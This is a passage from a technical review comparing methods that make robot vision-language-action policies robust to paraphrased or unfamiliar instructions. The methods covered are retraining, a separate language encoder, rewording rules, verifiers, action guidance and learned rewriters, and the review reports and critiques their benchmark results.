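OpenWAM also gained 58 points on LangGap's tasks with new destinations, a category in which π0.5 had failed every time in Hou and Zhao's tests. On LIBERO's original tasks, two of the models stayed within a point of their earlier scores and OpenWAM lost about five.

The averages in the table somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the target labels covered many of the same scenes and requests as the tests, although the models never saw the movements for those requests. In scenes without labels, InternW0-Δ succeeded 67.7% of the time on LIBERO-CF and 45.8% on LangGap, and OpenWAM 49.6% and 39.2%. These scenes had a different mix of tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable with the table, but the models were clearly doing more than recalling labelled images.

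In a small trial with a real two-armed robot, the demonstrations showed it pressing only a red button. When asked to press a green or blue button instead, OpenWAM and LingBot-VA failed in all ten attempts and InternW0-Δ succeeded in four. After training with target labels, all three succeeded every time. Pressing a blue button takes much the same movement as pressing a red one, so each policy mainly had to learn where to direct that movement.

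Training on target labels can't teach the policy a new grasp and may make an existing one worse. In a separate test of placing objects, LingBot-VA's grasp success rate fell from 95% to 64% after the extra training. Ji and colleagues suspect this happened because its video and movement components share too much of the network. They did not test paraphrases. Their method makes the policy act on the object it has matched to the instruction, so it helps only if the match is right.

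The three ways of adding contrast differ in what they hold constant:

| Method | Held constant | Varied | New material required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECT | Instruction | Scene and movement | Replayed recordings, or demonstrations in new layouts |
| CAST | Image | Instruction and movement | Machine-written instructions and short movements |
| Linear decodability supervision | Image | Instruction and labelled target | Object outlines |

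### A separate encoder for the instruction

Changing the network can help with paraphrases without adding sentences to the training data. Yin and Zhang traced part of VLA-Adapter's trouble with paraphrases to the way its backbone encodes the instruction and the image together. Their method, Grounded Semantic Re-binding, passes the instruction through T5, a language model that receives no images, and combines the output with the image later. T5 stays frozen, so robot training can't alter what it has learned about words.

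How T5 is added depends on the model. In VLA-Adapter, the backbone still receives the image, but its instruction is always "perform the task". Only T5 passes the real instruction to the movement network, which learns from scratch. In SmolVLA, T5's output enters earlier, at the positions where the backbone normally processes words, so it can interact with the image. π0.5 already handled paraphrases fairly well, so Yin and Zhang kept the real instruction and added T5 as a supplement.

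Every version was trained only on the original wordings of the ten Goal tasks. The figures are success rates (%) before and after the change.

| Model | Original wording | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 → 98.0 | 46.8 → 70.9 |
| SmolVLA | 72.0 → 78.0 | 4.5 → 49.1 |
| π0.5 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 73.6 → 75.6 |

The gains for the two smaller models are large, and they come from the full set of 4,092 paraphrases. Simply adding T5 did not produce them. When VLA-Adapter had T5 but its backbone still received the real instruction, success was only 47.3%. Giving T5 the wrong instruction lowered this to 44.0%, while giving the backbone the wrong instruction lowered it to 5.1%. The policy had learned to rely on the backbone and made little use of T5, the more stable source.

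The case is weak for π0.5. Feeding a wrong instruction through T5 reduced its success by less than two points, so T5 had little influence on what the robot did. The two-point gain also comes from a single training run. In the Greek study, success with the harder English rewordings ranged from 87.2% to 93.8% across three runs of the same recipe, so a two-point gain could well disappear in a second run.

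Yin and Zhang also ran a small pilot with a real arm, using six tasks in one scene and five attempts per wording. The ordinary VLA-Adapter made the same movement whatever the instruction and never succeeded. The modified one succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts with the original wording and 12 of 30 with paraphrases. It succeeded only on three of the four picking tasks and on neither stacking task. The paraphrases were very mild, mostly "grasp" for "pick up". The pilot shows that the modified robot could use its instructions to tell some tasks apart, but it can't show how much the change helps with paraphrases, because the ordinary version failed even with the original wording.

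### Removing the vision-language model

Yin and Zhang took the idea further in ParaVLA, a model with 0.33 billion parameters and no vision-language backbone. T5 processes the instruction once per task, a separate network called DINOv2 processes the images, and only the action expert combines their outputs.

In a test with one paraphrase per task, ParaVLA succeeded in 92% of rollouts with the original wording and 91% with the paraphrase. Yin and Zhang call this near-perfect robustness to rewording, which is too generous because ParaVLA's success rate on the whole of LIBERO-Para was 72.5%, about 20 points below its score with the original wording. That is still excellent for its size, since π0.5 is about eleven times as large and scored 73.6%.

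In another experiment, they kept ParaVLA's design but replaced T5 with the language component of SmolVLA's backbone. The success rate was 85% with the original wording but fell to 41% with the paraphrases. The instruction and the image were still separate, so separating them isn't enough to handle paraphrases. The choice of language model also matters, and T5 seems to give differently worded requests more similar representations than SmolVLA's language component does.

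ParaVLA did not improve as expected when Yin and Zhang gave it a larger version of DINOv2. They contrast this with vision-language models, which usually improve with size, and call it a critical bottleneck for the design.

Unfamiliar objects may be a more serious limit for a household robot. DINOv2 was trained on images without text, so ParaVLA has to learn from its demonstrations which words refer to which objects. It may recognise "cooker" as another name for a stove in its demonstrations, but it has no obvious way to find a whisk that appears in none of them. The experiments covered only the ten Goal tasks and their familiar objects.

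## Methods that leave the trained policy unchanged

Training or redesigning a policy takes robot data, computing power and access to the model. A developer who has only a finished policy can still change the instruction it receives, or choose among the movements it proposes. In the oracle searches, a policy often had a skill that the user's wording failed to trigger, which gives some reason to expect this to work.

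### Rules for rewording a request

Watts and Cui turned the results of many trials into a short list of written rules:

1. A vision-language model writes seven natural and two convoluted phrasings of each task in a training set. The policy tries each one 36 times in simulation. Phrasings from the oracle searches join the set.
2. Claude reads the scores and writes 10 to 20 rules about which wordings work.
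3. When a user makes a request, a language model rewrites it once under these rules. The policy receives the rewritten version for the whole attempt.

Only eight of the training tasks could run in simulation. For the others, which exist only as recordings, Watts and Cui scored each phrasing by how closely the policy's predicted gripper setting matched the demonstrated one. This score correlated only moderately with real success (0.54 within a task).

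One rule for π0 was never to change "plate" to "dish". Another was never to change "coke" to "cola", "soda" or just "can". A third was to replace "onto" with "on" and "into" with "in".

Watts and Cui tested the rules on 12 tasks that had contributed no scores. Success rates rose by 16% to 27% in relative terms, depending on the type of request and the language model that did the rewriting. The absolute gain was only 4 to 6.5 percentage points because the original success rates were low. The table shows success rates (%) with Claude as the rewriter. The last two columns are calculated from the published relative gains.

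| Requests | Unchanged | Rephrased without the rules | Rephrased with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoluted, machine-written | 24.5 | 24.4 | 30.9 |
| Natural, machine-written | 26.0 | 29.9 | 31.3 |
| From people | 23.0 | 25.2 | 28.0 |

The rules account for the whole gain on convoluted requests. Rephrasing alone produced a little under half of the gain on requests from people and most of the gain on natural machine-written requests. Even with the rules, π0 did worse than the 36.1% success rate it achieved with the canonical instructions. When the language models rephrased the canonical instructions without the rules, success fell to 30.5%, although that comparison has only one sentence per task.

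On LIBERO, the same procedure raised π0.5's success from 93.6% to 97.8% on ten held-out tasks that had been part of fine-tuning. It made no difference on ten tasks from outside fine-tuning. Much of the gain may come from a single rule that replaces "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove". This rule raised success by 45 points on about nine of the 200 test phrases. If all nine belonged to the fine-tuned tasks, it alone would account for about 4 of the 4.2 points. The rules may therefore mostly fix words already known to cause trouble, in which case they won't help with problem words that nobody has tested.

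Some effects of wording, such as the opposite effects of "purple" in the two eggplant tasks, don't fit any general rule. When Watts and Cui asked for LIBERO rules that held on every task, the list changed little and brought no improvement. The successful lists came from asking for rules that helped on average.

The user also has to wait before the robot moves. One model first takes about 2.5 seconds to describe the request and the scene. The rewriting then takes about 10 seconds with Claude, 17 with Gemini and 1 to 2 with Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model that ran locally. Qwen's gains were similar to those of the two larger models, so most of the delay seems avoidable.

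### Scoring several phrasings and movements

CoVer, from *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), chooses among several rewrites of the instruction as the robot works. Before the robot starts, a vision-language model writes eight phrasings, which takes about 11 seconds. Each time the robot plans a movement, the policy proposes five movements for each phrasing, and a separate verifier network scores all 40 against the user's original instruction. CoVer picks the phrasing with the highest average score, and the robot carries out that phrasing's highest-scoring movement.

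Training a verifier would normally require examples of wrong movements, but robot datasets contain mostly successes. Kwok and colleagues got around this by treating the movements from other demonstrations as wrong answers. The verifier converts each image and instruction into a vector f, and each movement into a vector a. Training raises the score of the matching pair i compared with the rest of the batch by minimising

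−log[exp(fᵢ · aᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(fᵢ · aⱼ)],

together with the same expression with the roles of f and a reversed.

Kwok and colleagues tested CoVer on seven SIMPLER tasks with instructions from embodied red teaming. Three of the tasks had unfamiliar objects and distractors. The figures are average success rates in percent.

| Policy | Four familiar tasks | Three unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 41.5 | 29.7 |
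| π0 with one random rephrasing | 42.3 | 28.7 |
| π0 trained on paraphrases | 44.0 | 48.7 |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| π0 trained on paraphrases, with CoVer | 65.5 | 62.0 |

A random rephrasing hardly changed the averages, so the gain came from choosing well among the candidates. In two tasks with a real arm, CoVer beat the paraphrase-trained π0 by 30 and 60 points. On PolaRiS, a harder simulated benchmark, CoVer raised π0.5's average success from 3.8% to 13.1%. Most of that increase came from one task, scrubbing a pan.

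The CoVer paper reports that the verifier adds about 8 milliseconds per step, but this excludes the time the policy needs to propose the extra movements. π0.5 took 56 milliseconds to produce one movement and 865 milliseconds to produce 32, and the tests used 40.

### Why CoVer fell behind in another test

Watts and Cui later ran CoVer on their 12 tasks, where π0 succeeded less often with it than without it. Adding CoVer reduced the success rate from 24.5% to 21.6% on convoluted requests, from 26.0% to 22.8% on natural machine-written ones, and from 36.1% to 26.4% on the canonical instructions.

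Neither the choice of policy nor the definition of success explains the conflict. Watts and Cui used a π0 already trained on paraphrases, but CoVer had also helped such a π0 in the original tests, with all seven instructions. Watts and Cui also reached the same conclusions when they used the first-success rule from the original tests.

The choice of test instructions probably matters more. Kwok and colleagues used one red-teaming instruction per task and never tested the canonical ones. Switching to another phrasing helps more when the first one is bad, which could explain why CoVer's largest loss was on canonical wording. It can't explain the loss on convoluted requests, where CoVer also did worse than a single rephrasing without rules (24.3%). The verifier seems to have chosen badly on those tasks.

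The verifier was trained on the Bridge recordings, so it could have been less reliable on Watts and Cui's seven unfamiliar tasks, although it had worked with unfamiliar objects in the original tests. When it had to distinguish demonstrated movements from randomly chosen ones in those tests, about 24% of the movements it accepted were wrong. Distinguishing between two plausible movements from the same scene should be harder.

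Watts and Cui confirmed that their set-up reproduced the published results with the verifier off, but they don't report reproducing the gains with it on. Running CoVer in their set-up with the original seven instructions would show whether the set-up or the choice of tasks caused the difference. Until someone does this, the gains are best regarded as specific to the tasks and wordings in the original study.

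### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Rewording is little help if the policy ignores the instruction and performs the scene's familiar task. *When Vision Overrides Language*, the source of LIBERO-CF, proposes Counterfactual Action Guidance for this problem. At each step, the system predicts one movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

guided movement = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀).

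Here a₁ is the movement with the instruction, a₀ is the movement without it, and ω sets the strength. With ω = 1, the arm makes the ordinary movement a₁. Suppose the arm would move 10 cm right without an instruction, towards a familiar cup, and 4 cm right when told to fetch the left cup. With ω = 1.5, it moves 10 + 1.5 × (4 − 10) = 1 cm right, and with ω = 3, it moves 8 cm left. The researchers used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more on the scene. Larger values made the movements less accurate.

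The simpler version gets a₀ by giving the same policy a blank instruction. The other version also leaves the original policy unchanged, but it requires training a second policy that never receives language. Each table cell gives the rate (%) on LIBERO-CF without guidance, with the blank-instruction version, and with the second policy.

| Model | Touched named object | Completed requested task | Completed training task |
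|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 / 5.8 / 11.3 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 2.1 | 78.6 / 76.3 / 41.0 |
| π0 | 28.8 / 31.9 / 37.3 | 9.6 / 9.6 / 10.4 | 45.0 / 27.6 / 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 / 40.5 / 46.3 | 13.2 / 16.8 / 21.7 | 60.9 / 43.5 / 36.2 |

Guidance was better at preventing the wrong task than at producing the right one. With guidance, the second policy, π0, completed the training task 19 points less often but the requested task less than one point more often. Preventing the wrong task may still be worthwhile, for instance if the robot would otherwise put something in the bin.

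On a real arm, the second-policy version raised π0.5's average success by 17.2 points. Its effect depended on what π0.5 had learned. With no demonstrations of the left cup, the right cup or the basket, π0.5 failed all ten attempts at each, with or without guidance. With two demonstrations of each, guidance raised success from 4 to 8 out of 10 on the left cup and from 2 to 5 on the right, while success on the basket stayed at 8. The time to produce a set of movements rose from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the second policy nearly doubled the memory required.

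These experiments test requests for different tasks, not paraphrases. Guidance could also make a misreading worse. If a policy takes "sideboard" to mean the plate, the instruction shifts its movement towards the plate, and guidance would increase that shift.

### Stable Language Guidance

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* combines a similar form of guidance with averaging over paraphrases. The averaging happens during training, where the loss is the mean error over K paraphrases of the instruction:

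loss = (1/K) Σₖ −log π(a | o, ℓₖ).

Here π(a | o, ℓₖ) is the probability the policy gives the demonstrated movement a, given the image o and the paraphrase ℓₖ. This part is similar to ordinary training on paraphrases and changes the policy's weights, so only the guidance can be used on a finished policy.

Across five kinds of rewording in LIBERO's Goal suite, guidance alone raised π0's average success from 45.1% to 49.3%, while paraphrase training alone raised it to 66.8%. π0.5 started at 75.6% and gained less than one point from either one alone and three points from both together. None of the versions helped π0.5 much when the instruction described an object instead of naming it (for example, a wine bottle as a sealed container for "grape-based drinks"), and success stayed between 26% and 31%.

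The results with blank instructions are hard to reconcile with the method. If the instruction is blank, the predictions with and without it are the same, so the formula has no difference to amplify and should change nothing. Yet π0's success with blank instructions rose from 25.2% to 63.4% when the researchers added guidance. They also plot separate training curves for the versions with guidance, so the guided and unguided policies may have had different weights. If they did, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding guidance to a trained policy.

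### Learning what to say to a policy

Instead of writing rules, developers can train a language model to find wording that works. Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Grounder*, did this by reinforcement learning. For each scene and request, the language model proposes several commands and the unchanged policy tries each one. The training signal for a command is

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

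Training makes commands with a positive value more likely and the others less likely. In use, the model rewrites each request once.

The gains were largest on VL-Think, a benchmark in which the robot must put an object on the board that shows a named symbol, such as a traffic sign. OpenVLA's average success rose from 24.4% to 63.9% and π0's from 18.3% to 40.0%. The language model finds the right board in the picture and replaces "sunrise icon" with "white card with yellow sun", so the policy no longer has to recognize a sunrise icon from its name. On two tasks with several ordinary objects, the average gains were only 6 to 7 points.

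After training, the model often replaced object names with descriptions, for instance "champagne glass" with "tall white glass". This conflicts with Watts and Cui's advice to keep an object's everyday name. The best wording probably depends on whether the policy can match the name to the object.

Watts and Cui slightly overstate the case when they argue that a method like this learns each task separately, so nothing transfers to new ones. A rewriter trained with π0 raised OpenVLA's average success from 57.0% to 62.0%, compared with 64.0% for one trained with OpenVLA itself. Another, trained with π0 in simulation, helped a different policy on a real arm reach the target in 38 of 50 attempts instead of 26. But these tests changed the policy and the robot more than the kind of task.

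In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a model that can issue a new command each time the policy plans a movement. The model first learned from captions of robot videos. The researchers then tested 16 variations of its command sequences on the policy and trained the model on the best ones. In one trial, a person took a green cube out of the correct basket while the robot was working. π0.5 alone put the cube in the wrong basket, but when the model was added, it issued a new command and the robot corrected the mistake. In simulation, average success was 75.0% with continual commands and 71.3% with a single rewrite of the instruction.

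The system also learns when to leave an instruction unchanged. A predictor estimates how much rewriting will help, and the system rewrites only if the estimate is above a threshold. The researchers collected cases in which rewriting had lowered success and set the threshold above the estimates for about 90% of them, to limit rewriting to about 10% of such cases. In new simulated cases where rewriting would lower success, the system rewrote 9.3% of the time, compared with 38.9% when it acted on any estimate of zero or more. The 10% limit holds only if new cases resemble those used to set the threshold, which is hard to ensure in a home.

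Jeong and colleagues also report better results than the unaided policy on 13 new combinations of learned behaviours and two new real-world tasks. The model can therefore help with tasks outside its search if the policy has the necessary skills.

### A language model above the policy

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) addresses requests that no single command can express, such as one for a vegetarian sandwich without tomatoes. A vision-language model interprets the scene and the request, then gives a π0 policy one short command at a time, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". It chooses a new command every second, or immediately if the user says something like "that's not trash".

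Hi Robot trains both its policy and the upper model that gives it commands, rather than placing a language model above a finished policy. The researchers divided demonstrations into skills lasting one to three seconds, labelled each skill, and trained the policy on those labels. To train the upper model, they showed another model an image and a label and had it invent a request that might have led to that action. The upper model therefore learned to give commands that the policy had been trained on. They report that the system beat both a single VLA and a version in which a general-purpose vision-language model gave the commands. A developer who put a language model above an existing policy without this training would still have to find wording the policy handles well.

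### Cost and transfer

| Method | Preparation | Extra work during use | Transfer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing rules | Thousands of scored phrasings | One rewrite, taking about 4 to 20 seconds | New tasks with the same policy |
| CoVer | A verifier trained on robot recordings | Eight phrasings at the start, then 40 movements per step | New tasks, with conflicting results |
| Counterfactual Action Guidance | None, or a second policy | Two predictions per step | Different requests in familiar scenes |
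| VLA Grounder | Reinforcement learning with rollouts | One rewrite | Other policies and a real arm |
| Jeong and colleagues' command model | Search with rollouts, and a set of cases for the threshold | A new command each time the policy plans | New combinations of tasks |
| Hi Robot | Labelled skills and invented requests | A new command about every second | New combinations of skills |

Counterfactual Action Guidance with a blank instruction is the easiest to try, but it addresses policies that ignore the instruction, not unfamiliar wording. For unfamiliar wording, the rules have the clearest evidence of transfer to new tasks, though only in simulation. Their scores come from one policy, so a developer would have to repeat the trials for another.

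### When a rewrite changes the request

Rewriting a request can change its meaning. One of CoVer's tasks was to put a zucchini on a towel, which the instruction called a "patterned cloth". Three of the eight rephrasings replaced the cloth with a plate, including "Place the green squash upright on the blue plate". Kwok and colleagues argue that poor rephrasings matter little because the verifier scores movements against the original instruction. That helps only when the verifier detects that a movement is heading for the wrong place.

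Shodiev and colleagues used a language model to check 6,416 rewrites from the two tasks with several ordinary objects, and 98.9% kept the original object and destination. The errors included confusing watering cans with cups. The checker was the untrained version of the model that wrote the commands, so it may have made some of the same mistakes. The audit also left out the symbol tasks, where the rewriter is more likely to pick the wrong target.

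In simulation, success is measured against the original task, so a rewritten instruction that changes the request usually counts as a failure, and the reported gains already account for it. For a user, though, this failure can be worse than a missed grasp, which leaves the object where it was, because a robot given a clear but incorrect command may complete the wrong task.

Written rules have the advantage that a person can check them before the robot uses them. For example, changing "dish" to "plate" is harmless when there is only one plate on the table, but wrong if the user wants the baking dish beside it. A person reviewing the rules could limit that one to scenes without a baking dish, whereas a learned rewriter has no list of rules to correct. A robot could also read its rewritten command aloud before moving, giving the user a chance to object. Hi Robot can already speak confirmations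 and ask for clarification.
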